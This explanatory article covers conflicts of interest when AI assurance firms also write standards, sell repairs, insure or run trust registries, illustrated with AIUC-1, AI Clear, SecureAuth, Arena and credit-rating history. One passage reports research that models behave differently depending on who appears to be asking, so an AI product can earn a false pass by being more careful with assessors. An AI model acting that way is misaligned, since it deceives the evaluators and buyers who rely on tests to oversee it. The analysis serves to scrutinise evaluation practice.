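# Conflicts of interest when AI assurance firms also run the trust registry

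## What assurance firms, repair sellers and trust registries do

AI assurance is the work of checking an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. The assessor is the firm that does the checking, whether it calls itself an auditor, rater, certifier or evaluator. The assessed company is the one whose system or controls are checked. Relying parties are the buyers, insurers, regulators and sometimes software that act on the verdict without repeating the check. Some assessors also sell remediation, which is paid work or products that fix the faults an assessment found. Some keep a trust registry, a list for people or machines of the systems or companies that currently hold a score or certificate. A firm that does all of this has several financial interests in its verdicts, and relying parties have little means of telling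 whether those interests influenced a verdict.

Assurance exists because buyers cannot see how good an AI system is, and sellers, who know more, have every reason to show the good parts. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the newsletter fathomai, lists three properties of AI that make this worse: the same input can produce different outputs, evaluators often cannot see how a model reaches an answer, and an AI agent acts through long chains of decisions that no single output reveals. A system that passed last month may behave differently today. If buyers cannot tell a careful maker from a careless one, they will not pay extra for care, and the careful maker loses its reason to spend money on it. An outside check can restore that reason if buyers trust it, as the mark of the testing company Underwriters Laboratories did for toasters.

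That proviso raises the same problem again, because buyers cannot judge the assessor either. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told fathomai that "there's no way of telling externally whether a company is equipped" for the work. Large companies rely on reputation and call one of a handful of known firms. Older industries use accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognizes an assessor as competent and impartial.

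### One product, from criteria to delisting

In an invented example, a small software company called Harrow sells Docket, an AI agent that decides refund requests for online shops. A furniture retailer would like to use Docket but wants some proof that it will not refuse refunds to customers who are owed them.

Someone first has to write down what "good enough" means. In a settled industry, a standards body writes the standard that everyone else relies on, funded by membership fees and sales of the document. For a product like Docket, there may be no such standard. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds evaluations, told fathomai that evaluators work out the criteria with the client "a hundred percent of the time". So Harrow pays the assessor to help draft the criteria that Harrow must then meet. Suppose they agree that Docket may get no more than 2 percent of refund decisions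 wrong and may never show one customer another customer's order.

Harrow pays again for the testing. The assessor's staff write trial refund requests, run them through Docket and score the answers. What they can find depends on the access Harrow gives them, which might be only a login or might include logs, internal instructions and time with the engineers. Agents are hard to test even with full access. According to Brown, an outside auditor can at best attack the system to make it misbehave, or test small components and then judge the whole. The person who decides on the certificate relies on these results, which the retailer will probably never see.

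Deciding whether a system passes is separate work from testing it. Someone judges whether a borderline result counts as a failure, decides what the certificate will cover, and signs. The fee from Harrow, the company being assessed, also pays for this work, an arrangement the bond-rating business calls issuer-pays. The retailer and any insurer rely on the signature. Docket fails because it refused too many valid requests and twice disclosed a stranger's address.

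Harrow can fix the faults itself or buy help from a consultant, a company that sells filtering software, or the assessor's own repair business. Harrow pays for the repair, whoever does it, and for the retest. Nobody outside Harrow relies on the repair until the retest. If the assessor sold the repair, the retest becomes self-review, because the assessor is judging work that it, or a firm tied to it, has done or sold. A retest might cover the two known faults or the whole product, and a narrow one will miss anything the repair broke elsewhere.

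Docket passes the second time, and the registry keeper adds an entry with the product's name, version, scope and expiry date. Harrow may pay a listing fee, or the listing may come with the certificate. The retailer looks Docket up. Its purchasing software may also check the registry, and can automatically reject any supplier that isn't listed. An insurer may use the same entry to price a policy covering Docket's mistakes, which Harrow or the retailer would pay for.

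Six months later Harrow swaps in a newer language model, and the registry entry describes a product that Harrow no longer sells. The assessor can retest Docket at Harrow's expense, and the keeper can renew the entry. Otherwise the keeper should delist Docket, which means removing the entry or marking the certificate as no longer valid. Nobody pays for a delisting, and the keeper loses a listing and, if it is also the assessor, a client. The retailer relies on delisting more than on any other step, but may not hear of it because it checked the list only once, in the spring.

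### Six roles

Six organizations could divide this work, or one could do all of it. The last column below lists what the organization in each role stands to lose by being strict.

| Role | What the holder does | Who usually pays | What strictness costs the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Sets the criteria | Members, readers, or the assessed company | Adoption, if few companies can meet the criteria |
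| Testing | Gathers evidence on the system | The assessed company | Possibly the next contract |
| Deciding on the certificate | Turns evidence into a verdict | The assessed company, often in the same fee | Possibly the renewal |
| Selling repair | Fixes the faults | The assessed company | Nothing; more faults mean more work |
| Keeping the registry | Adds, renews and delists entries | The assessed company or the assessor | Entries, and the fees that come with them |
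| Insuring | Pays when the product causes a covered loss | The assessed company or the buyer | Premiums from customers it turns away |

Six roles make fifteen possible pairs, some more worrying than others. Many firms both test and decide without much trouble, since both roles depend on the same fee. An insurer that also tests has some reason to be strict, because it pays the claims when a bad product gets through. An assessor that also sells repairs, or owns the registry that lists its clients, has a second source of income that depends on the verdict. Some AI assurance firms already hold several of these roles.

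### The false pass and the false alarm

Rigor is how reliably an assessment passes products that meet the criteria and fails those that don't. Certifying a product that breaches the criteria is a false pass, and failing a product that meets them is a false alarm. An assessor could avoid all false passes by failing every product, or all false alarms by passing every product, so a claim of rigor has to cover both errors.

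Chance alone produces plenty of each. Suppose that Docket really gets 3 percent of refund decisions wrong, against the limit of 2 percent. The assessor runs 100 independent trial requests and passes Docket if two or fewer go wrong. The number of wrong answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of a false pass is

P(pass) = 0.97^100 + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97^99 + 4,950 × 0.03² × 0.97^98 ≈ 0.42.

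A sound product, with a true error rate of 1 percent, would fail the same 100-request test about 8 percent of the time. If the assessor runs 1,000 trials and allows 20 errors, the chance of a false pass falls to about 3 percent and the chance of a false alarm to roughly one in a thousand. Both versions follow the rules. The difference is the number of trials, which Harrow pays for. If Harrow took the 100-request test three times without changing Docket, it would have about an 80 percent chance of passing at least once.

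The retailer also needs to know what share of listed products breach the criteria. If one applicant in five resembles the faulty Docket and the rest resemble the sound product, about one in ten products listed after the short test will breach them. The long test reduces that to fewer than one in a hundred, but a reader could not tell from the list which test was used.

An AI product that is more careful with an assessor than with a customer would earn a false pass, and running more trials would not correct the error. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, whose researchers gave models the same tasks and found that their behavior changed depending on who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, though answers to AI lab employees tended to be more cautious.

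The two errors also affect different people. Harrow notices a false alarm the day it arrives and complains to the firm it pays. A false pass hurts the shop's customers, perhaps months later, and they may never trace the harm to the certificate. An assessor that depends on Harrow's fees will therefore hear far more about false alarms than about false passes. Income from repair instead encourages false alarms, since every extra fault, real or not, is a possible sale. The two pressures need not cancel out, because an assessor could overstate the faults in the first round, sell Harrow the repair, and then be lenient on the retest.

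### Conflict of interest and fraud

A conflict of interest is a standing pressure on judgment. It exists before the assessor starts work and remains even if every verdict is right. Fraud is a knowing falsehood, such as a report on tests that nobody ran. Much of what could go wrong in Docket's case is not fraud. The assessor must decide whether to run 100 trials or 1,000, whether a leaked address is a major fault, and whether the retest covers the whole product. An assessor could settle each of these in Harrow's favor, sincerely think each decision reasonable, and never write an untrue sentence.

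Fraud and conflicts of interest call for different evidence and different remedies. An investigator can prove fraud from the papers of a single case, for example by finding that the test logs do not exist. A single verdict almost never shows that a conflict influenced it, because a lenient decision and an honest close call look the same on paper. Investigators have to compare many verdicts, either across firms that earn their money in different ways or before and after a change in the rules. Prosecution may deter liars, but it does little about a sincere assessor who needs the client to renew. For that problem, it is more useful to ask who pays and who holds which role.

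Auditors face social as well as financial pressure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who work alongside a company's staff come to see them as friends, which makes criticism hard. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called that setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Payment is still the clearest source of pressure, and people in the trade admit it. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told fathomai that when clients pay, there will always be a perception that impartiality has been lost. His solution is to have accreditors oversee the audit firms.

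### The White House accord

These questions became urgent on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

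In November, Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objected that the accord does not define who qualifies to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor. One of Desai's examples is an evaluator that reviews controls it helped to design, which is self-review.

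Under the accord, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The longer account in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) covers all four layers but contains no definition of "auditor", "evaluator" or "independent", and no rule on who pays the assessor or what else the assessor may sell.

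Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and would probably gain if the government or the industry adopted the minimum qualifications and accreditation that Desai recommends. That is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but anyone can check Desai's reading of the text, and people with other interests had already asked for similar terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared eleven days before the signing. Its signatories, some of whom run evaluation firms, want evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and that take no payment that depends on their findings. The second condition would rule out a large repair contract. The third would forbid a bonus for a pass but would still let the assessed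 company pay an ordinary fee. None of the letter's five conditions concerns who keeps a public list of results.

Because there is no common definition, the signatories can write their own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic names the nonprofits METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators. This is a real standard, but the company being assessed wrote it and chose the organizations that meet it.

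In early December, AI labs agreed to a set of dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each lab is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The minimum internal standards for the controls that the auditor will examine are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

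## AI assurance firms that hold several of these roles

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes the criteria for its own certificate, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance tied to it. Schellman, whose chief executive wants the White House accord to define independence, audits for that certificate. Other firms keep public lists that grade companies, score AI agents or rank models, and they earn money from the companies on the list or from the people who consult it.

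A combined role shows that a firm is under pressure, not that it has distorted a verdict. Among the firms below, outside researchers have looked for distorted results on a large scale at Arena, a company that ranks AI models.

### AIUC and the AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Mindgard sells testing for AI agents, so it gains when companies want AIUC-1 certification. The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. It covers dangers that older security certificates leave out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Security chiefs from large companies advise on the standard through a consortium, which had more than 60 members in February 2026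 and more than 250 by a later count from Sensiba, one of the accredited auditors.

AIUC shares the work of certifying with those auditors. In its announcement of the partnership, Schellman (2026) said it would collect audit evidence, write detailed reports and provide "certification guidance". AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an accounting firm, describes a longer process in which the agent is tested for hallucination, prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and data leaks, and the company seeking certification fixes any weaknesses found. Sensiba then assesses the technical, legal and operational evidence against the requirements and sends a final report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

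The auditor and AIUC therefore both influence the verdict. A buyer would want to know whether AIUC can issue a certificate over an auditor's objection. Mindgard says the accredited auditor is responsible for testing, but Schellman's account differs and is the better guide because Schellman is a party to the arrangement.

AIUC also accredits the auditors, a power that falls outside the six roles. For ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how a company manages AI, outside bodies accredit the auditors. Schellman got its ISO 42001 accreditation from ANAB, a US accreditation board, and its AIUC-1 accreditation from AIUC. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard therefore rests on AIUC's own authority. The accreditation does involve some screening, as Sensiba held a provisional accreditation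 before it announced the full one on 4 November 2026. But an auditor that doubted AIUC's tests would have to contradict the organization that lets it do AIUC-1 audits.

#### How much the tests can show

AIUC puts agents through more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, which sounds like the long version of Docket's test. If an agent failed none of n independent trials, a tester could be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate p was below the value that solves

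(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly p = 3/n.

For 5,000 trials that gives 0.06 percent. The trials are not independent, though. Mindgard explains that the 5,000 trials include many versions of the same kinds of attack, such as one injection typed directly, hidden in a web page or written in another language. If they consisted of 100 distinct attacks in 50 versions each, and an agent that resisted one version nearly always resisted the other 49, the test would provide about as much information as 100 independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 3 percent. The scenarios also have to suit the product, because an attack on a voice agent's speech recognition reveals little about an agent that writes code.

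AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", according to Zeltser, so the assessed company decides which of its products count as agents, which one to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. It also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the safety and society domains, where a company can meet some requirements with documents alone.

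AIUC handles products that change after certification better than many certifiers do. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must pass technical tests every quarter to keep it. If Harrow swapped in a new language model, a test would follow within about three months. But Mindgard notes that AIUC publishes no procedure for repairs or grace periods after a failed test, so a retailer can't tell whether Harrow would lose the certificate at once, get a month to fix the fault, or keep the certificate without outsiders learning of the failure. Mindgard advises companies to test all the time so that they "fail privately" first, which is sensible engineering advice but also describes the product Mindgard sells.

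#### The criticism and AIUC's reply

Zeltser's main concern is what he calls the incentive chain, in which AIUC writes the framework, runs the evaluations, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Both Zeltser and Mindgard report security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser considers issuer-pays bond rating the closest precedent. Mike Kim, who runs the AI governance consultancy Mycroft.io, told Mindgard that the certifier and the insurer being one entity "is something every buyer should understand before they commit".

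A company that fails certification cannot buy the insurance that goes with the certificate, so a strict verdict may lose AIUC an insurance customer as well as a certification client. AIUC's founders argue that insurance instead gives the firm a reason to be strict, because if it certifies and insures a dangerous agent, it has to pay the claims, which an ordinary auditor would not.

The founders' reply has some force, though less than it first appears to. AIUC is not itself a licensed insurer, according to Mindgard, which cites media reports. It designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission, while a licensed partner pays the claims; the reports name Beazley as one partner. Part of the commission may depend on how small the losses are, so a bad certificate could reduce AIUC's future income without making it pay for the damage. If the owner of a certified agent never bought a policy,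 the damage would not affect AIUC's insurance income at all. The strength of the founders' argument therefore depends on how many certified companies take out insurance and how much of the commission is at risk. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, bought the first policy backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. A handful of policies would be a weak restraint on AIUC, and it would take years of claims to see whether the restraint works.

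In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the much older American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, the usual report on a technology supplier's general controls. Their joint certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The AICPA's name will probably bring AIUC-1 to many buyers who had never heard of it. Accountants also have rules about their independence from clients, but those rules cover the tie between the accountant and Harrow, while Korman's objection is about the ties between AIUC's own lines of business.

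#### Where a buyer can look up a certificate

Companies often publicize the certificate themselves. On 18 November 2026, the finance software company BlackLine said it was the first agentic financial operations platform to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Companies also get a badge for their websites and sales material, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. An announcement is poor evidence a year later, because it stays online even if the company stops passing its quarterly tests. Buyers need a list that somebody updates, and since June 2026 some AIUC-1 holders have been on an updated list that AIUC does not own.

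### STAR, a registry with outside auditors

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a nonprofit that runs the STAR registry, a public record of the security and privacy controls of cloud and AI suppliers. CSA also writes the lists of controls that STAR uses, including an AI Controls Matrix, but outside assessors decide whether a company is certified. For instance, an entry can show an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which an accredited certification body issues and the assessed company pays for. STAR also accepts self-assessments, so a buyer has to check which kind of entry it is looking at.

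On 30 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies already in STAR could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries if they held the certificate. This partly separates the list from the certifier, which is an improvement on leaving holders to advertise. However, CSA is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so it helps write a standard whose certificates it displays. CSA collects no certification fee for this, and its interest is weaker than AIUC's, but it would still be awkward for CSA to announce that a standard it had contributed to was lax.

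The entries give little detail. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) covers a company that sells AI coaching for sales staff. It gives the version of the standard, AIUC-1 v1.0, and the date the entry was "created or renewed", 21 July 2025. It includes a general paragraph explaining that AIUC-1 verifies "a specific AI system or product", but it does not name Alpharun's system or an auditor, or give an expiry date. The same general paragraph appears in the *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, a company that makes customer service agents.

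The date on the Alpharun entry is puzzling. A 12-month certificate issued that day would have expired in July 2026 unless Alpharun renewed it. The date is also more than six months before Schellman announced that it had become the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as the date marking when Alpharun first appeared in a database, but a relying party can't tell from the entry. Software that checked only for the mark would treat current and expired certificates alike, and would reject a certified company that had never asked for a listing.

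### AI Clear: free grades and a $15,000 certification

AI Clear grades companies on how openly they disclose their use of AI. Eduardo Samayoa founded it after the US government refused him a visa in March 2026 with a letter that read to him as if a machine had made the decision. The registry covers more than 500 companies, mostly graded by software that collects public evidence and scores it against a published five-part rubric. Grades run from A+ to F, and anyone can look them up for free. They measure disclosure, so a company could get an A for candidly describing a harmful system.

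Samayoa described the business in an interview with Chowdhry, in *AI Clear*, and gave three reasons for calling it independent. He said that rated companies do not pay for their scores and that an internal firewall separates scoring from certification. He added that "we do not sell the cure", because AI Clear measures disclosure and defines the gap but leaves consultants and software companies to fill it.

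AI Clear's products fit those claims only in part:

| Product | What the customer gets | Price that Samayoa gives |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | A letter grade | Free |
| Certification | An audit of the company's AI documents against its public disclosures, a scorecard and a gap analysis | From $15,000 |
| Continuous monitoring | Reassessment every quarter | Roughly $25,000 to over $200,000 a year for clients that monitor a portfolio of companies |
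| Data access | Grades and analysis fed into the customer's own software | Not stated |

The first claim is true of the registry grade but not of the certificate, which the company under examination pays for. AI Clear therefore uses two payment models. Most of its revenue may come from relying parties, since one subscriber at the top of the monitoring price range would bring in as much money as 13 certifications at the starting price. Samayoa did not disclose revenue, so the actual split is unknown.

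"We do not sell the cure" is true in the narrow sense that a gap analysis doesn't fix anything. But the analysis does tell the company, part by part, what to add to its disclosures to score better, and AI Clear's software then grades those disclosures. That comes close to self-review, because AI Clear would be grading work done to its own instructions. The published rubric reduces the problem, since a company that pays nothing can read the same criteria and work out most of the gaps for itself. AI Clear could show how much the $15,000 buys beyond that by publishing how the grades of paying and non-paying companies change over time.

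The firewall is harder to judge because Samayoa did not explain who sits on each side, whether the people scoring can see the client list, or who settles disputes between the two sides. He said AI Clear was still setting up a methodology committee separate from himself as chief executive. Any rated company can contest a score against the evidence behind it, and AI Clear is checking a sample of its automated scores by hand before it publishes more. These are useful protections against error, but appeals catch scores that are too low much more often than scores that are too high, since a company with an undeserved A has no reason to appeal.

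AI Clear also plans to study whether its grades are valid, which few young rating firms attempt. It will check whether companies that regulators pursued over AI from 2022 to 2025 score below a B. The study needs a comparison group. If 80 percent of the pursued companies scored below a B, that would be good evidence for the grades if only 30 percent of other companies did, but not if 80 percent did. The timing is also a problem, because AI Clear would be grading companies years after regulators pursued them. Some will have rewritten their disclosures because of the case, and others may get a poor grade partly because the case is now public.

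Samayoa's favorite memory from the business is of a company he had never spoken to that looked up its own score and got in touch. The story shows how a free registry can bring in customers. A company unhappy with its public grade has a reason to call the firm that gave it, and that firm sells certification.

### SecureAuth and DigiCert: registries from security vendors

SecureAuth, which sells software for controlling who can log in to what, opened its Agent Trust Registry to the public on 29 April 2026. The registry lists AI agents that businesses commonly use and gives each a trust score, details of its identity and governance, and recommendations for safe use. It is free to read, and SecureAuth (2026) calls it "vendor-neutral" and an "independent assessment". The agents' makers do not seem to pay for the scores, which removes the main reason to score them leniently.

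Here the money comes from companies that use agents, which buy SecureAuth's Agentic Authority, the platform the registry runs on. The platform finds agents that staff have installed without permission, limits what each agent may do and cuts off agents that misbehave. SecureAuth promises that the registry will tell security teams "exactly what controls to put in place", and it sells such controls. A low score therefore gives companies a reason to buy them, so SecureAuth gains from false alarms.

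SecureAuth benefits most if companies believe that agents are dangerous but manageable with the right software, which may well be true. It would not profit from frightening companies away from agents, because they would then have no agents to protect. Its chief executive, Geoff Mattson, said that businesses should adopt agents and will. To judge whether SecureAuth's interest in sales has influenced its scores, a reader could check whether its recommendations name measures that any supplier or a company's own staff can provide, and whether an agent's score depends on features that only SecureAuth's platform supplies. SecureAuth's announcement mentions a "consistent security framework" for every agent, but no outside reviewer and no way for an agent's maker to appeal.

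DigiCert, a certificate authority (a company that vouches for the identity of websites), now sells "passports" for AI agents. Each passport records the organization that owns the agent, a named person responsible for it, the systems it may access and the operations it may carry out. According to DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview*, customers can keep a private registry of all their agents and publish "select agents" in DigiCert's public one. DigiCert also sells the gateway that inspects an agent's traffic and blocks anything its passport does not allow.

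A passport for Docket could prove that Docket belongs to Harrow and may read order records. It would not show how often Docket refuses valid refunds. A hurried buyer could easily miss the difference, since DigiCert sells all of this under the name "AI Agent Trust". DigiCert also lets customers set the conditions for automatically revoking a passport, so an agent's owner has a say in when the agent loses its standing. That makes sense for an internal security tool. In a public registry, outsiders would want a say too, but DigiCert's product page describes no way for a person harmed by an agent to ask for its removal.

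### Arena and Gray Swan: public scoreboards

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena uses the votes to score each model. There is no pass mark, but developers advertise their positions and buyers use them to choose models, so the ranking serves much the same purpose as a trust registry. Arena began as a university research project and became a company in 2025. In September of that year, it started selling evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

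*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough outside study of how such a list can go wrong. It examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Arena let some large developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers had a conflict of interest of their own, because they worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena.

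Private testing can raise a score even when no version is better than the others. If all 27 versions had the same true quality and chance typically moved each measured score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 20 points above the truth on average. The same arithmetic applies to Docket's repeated tests, but here outsiders would not know how many attempts there had been. In practice some versions really are better, and picking the best one is ordinary product development. The problem is that the winner's score also includes votes it gained by chance.

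The researchers also found that data was shared unevenly. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2 and 20.4 percent of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. This data helps a developer train for the test. When the researchers trained a model on a mix with 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of 500 questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

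Arena rejected the charge of unfairness. It said its policy on testing before release had been public since 2024 and was open to every provider, and that a developer who chose to submit more models did not wrong the others. It called the researchers' simulation of private testing flawed and disputed their figures on open models. It also objected, fairly, that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the 112 percent gain does not measure a gain on the live ranking. The size of the effect on Arena itself remains uncertain. Arena did not dispute that private testing took place, and it said it would change how it chose which models to show.

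All the votes in the study date from before Arena started selling evaluations, so the study cannot show how that income affects the ranking. It does show that a list can favor its biggest participants before any of them is a paying customer. Arena depended on large developers for the models that drew visitors, and it gave them privileges that most readers of the list did not know about. Some of those developers are now also customers.

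Gray Swan, which sells security testing and protective software for AI, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. It has an incentive to be strict, because reported failures advertise the need for its products, but also to be lenient with developers that might hire it. Outsiders cannot tell which incentive is stronger, or whether either has affected the results.

### Who holds what

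| Organization | Roles it holds | Who pays | Safeguards it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Standard, testing, certificate, insurance through a licensed partner; also accredits auditors | Assessed company; commission on insurance | Outside auditors, quarterly tests, its stake in insurance losses |
| Schellman and Sensiba, for AIUC-1 | Evidence and audit report | Assessed company | Separation from AIUC's testing; accreditation by AIUC |
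| AI Clear | Rubric, grading, certificate, registry | Data subscribers; assessed company for certification | Firewall, published rubric, appeals, a planned committee |
| SecureAuth | Scoring framework, scoring, registry, protective software | Companies that use agents | One framework for all agents; free access |
| DigiCert | Agent passports, registry, enforcement software | Companies that own agents | Open standards, tamper-evident records, automatic revocation |
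| Arena | Voting rules, testing, public ranking | Developers that buy evaluations | Anonymous voting, published policy on private testing |
| Gray Swan | Testing, public tracker, protective software | Buyers of its testing and software | The same scenarios for rival developers' models |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for STAR | Standard, registry | Assessed company pays the outside assessor | Separate assessors, nonprofit status, public entries |

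SecureAuth comes closest to combining the three most important roles, since it scores agents, sells the protection that a poor score calls for, and owns the registry. But agent makers aren't its paying clients, so it lacks the familiar pressure to please the companies whose products it assesses. AIUC does face that pressure, because the companies it certifies pay it, and it also sells insurance. However, it doesn't sell repairs, and CSA owns the registry that lists its certificates. AI Clear runs the registry and is paid by some of the companies it grades. Its gap analysis is close to repair work but doesn't include it.

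## When the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor: credit ratings

Harrow, in the invented example, chooses and pays its assessor, and so do the companies that AIUC certifies. Bond issuers have chosen and paid their rating agencies for about fifty years, long enough for economists to measure the effect against bond prices and defaults. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA, the highest, to D, for a borrower already in default. The issuer, which borrows by selling bonds, is the assessed company, the rating agency is the assessor, and the relying parties are investors and the regulators whose rules refer to ratings.

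### Why investors stopped paying

Rating agencies at first earned their money from investors, who lose money when a grade is too generous and so had reason to pay for strict grading. But a grade is only a few letters long, so subscribers could easily pass it on, and the contracts that limited sharing were hard to enforce. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, repeat the economist Lawrence White's observation that the switch to charging issuers in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying.

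Economists call this kind of copying free riding. Suppose a rating costs $50,000 to produce and would save each of 100 investors $1,000. The rating is worth producing because the total saving is twice the cost. If 60 of the investors copy the grade from the other 40, the agency can collect at most $40,000, so it stops rating such bonds. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) reaches a similar result in a formal model: having investors pay is efficient if agencies can overcome free riding, but otherwise produces too little information.

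Issuers pay for ratings because a better grade lowers the interest they owe, and because some pension funds, money market funds and insurers may hold only bonds graded BBB or better, known as investment grade. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. Anyone could then read the grades for free, which ended the copying problem but left the agencies with customers who wanted high grades more than accurate ones. The fee is small compared with the debt. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the amount borrowed for most deals, so rating a $500 million bond would have cost at most $212,500. Agencies also earn some money from consulting and data, but issuers' fees are their main source of income.

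### Softening a grade to keep the client

The pressure is clearest in ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a company that buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for them by selling its own debt in layers, called tranches. The top tranche is paid first and usually has an AAA rating. Investors accept a low interest rate on AAA debt, so the bank arranging the deal wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

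Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied how an agency set the size of the AAA tranche. Their 2009 draft describes the process. The bank sends its terms to the agency's business manager, who forwards them to the manager of the analysts, and the business and analytical sides decide whether to take the deal. The bank and the agency then discuss the assumptions, such as how likely the loans are to default together. The bank has free access to the agency's software, so it often knows the probable answer before it asks. If the two cannot agree, the bank can pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency's rating. Many deals cannot go ahead without an AAA grade from a named agency.

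Suppose an agency's assumptions would allow 70 percent of a deal to be rated AAA, and the bank expects a rival to allow 75 percent. If the agency keeps its number, it may lose almost the whole fee over a five-point difference. It can close the gap by assuming that a few more loans will be repaid, or that they are a little less likely to default together. Those assumptions are uncertain, and an analyst could defend either number. The bank doesn't have to threaten to leave, because the agency already knows it can go to the rival. Harrow's assessor would be in the same position when it decided whether a leaked address was a major fault.

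### Shopping among honest agencies

In ratings shopping, the issuer asks several agencies for a grade, pays for the best and leaves the others unpublished. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that this can bias published ratings even if every agency's forecast is unbiased.

Suppose a bond's true quality is 70 on a scale of 100. Each agency estimates it honestly and independently, but the bond is hard to judge, so each estimate is equally likely to be 60 or 80. The estimates are correct on average, but if the issuer publishes only the highest, investors see 80 unless every agency estimated 60.

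| Agencies asked | Chance that the published score is 80 | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70 |
| 2 | 75% | 75 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 77.5 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 79.4 |

For n agencies whose estimates are off by e points in either direction, the average published score exceeds the truth by

e × (1 − 2^(1−n)).

The bias is therefore larger for products that are harder to judge. If agencies were off by only 1 point on a simple bond, asking three of them would raise the average published score by 0.75 points. If they were off by 10 points, the increase would be 7.5 points.

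Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet agencies raised grades more often than they lowered them until shortly before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Skreta and Veldkamp explain this timing by arguing that shopping for ratings did little harm as long as agencies mostly agreed, and that assets then became so complex that agencies disagreed widely.

Investors could subtract 7.5 points if they knew that every issuer asked three agencies, but they usually do not know how many an issuer asked, and a regulation that refers to "investment grade" makes no such correction. The same arithmetic applied to Meta's 27 private versions on Arena, and it would apply if Harrow got quotes and trial results from several assessors and hired the one whose test Docket passed.

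Shopping and softening also reinforce each other, since an agency that knows its client is comparing ratings has more to gain from a generous one. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models both, along with investors who take ratings at face value. In that model, competition between agencies can make the market less efficient because it lets issuers shop for ratings. In an earlier version, Bolton and colleagues suggested that issuers should pay before they see the rating, and that agencies should have to disclose every rating they produce. An agency paid upfront would lose nothing on that deal by being strict, and disclosure would reveal the low ratings as well as the high ones.

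### The reputation argument

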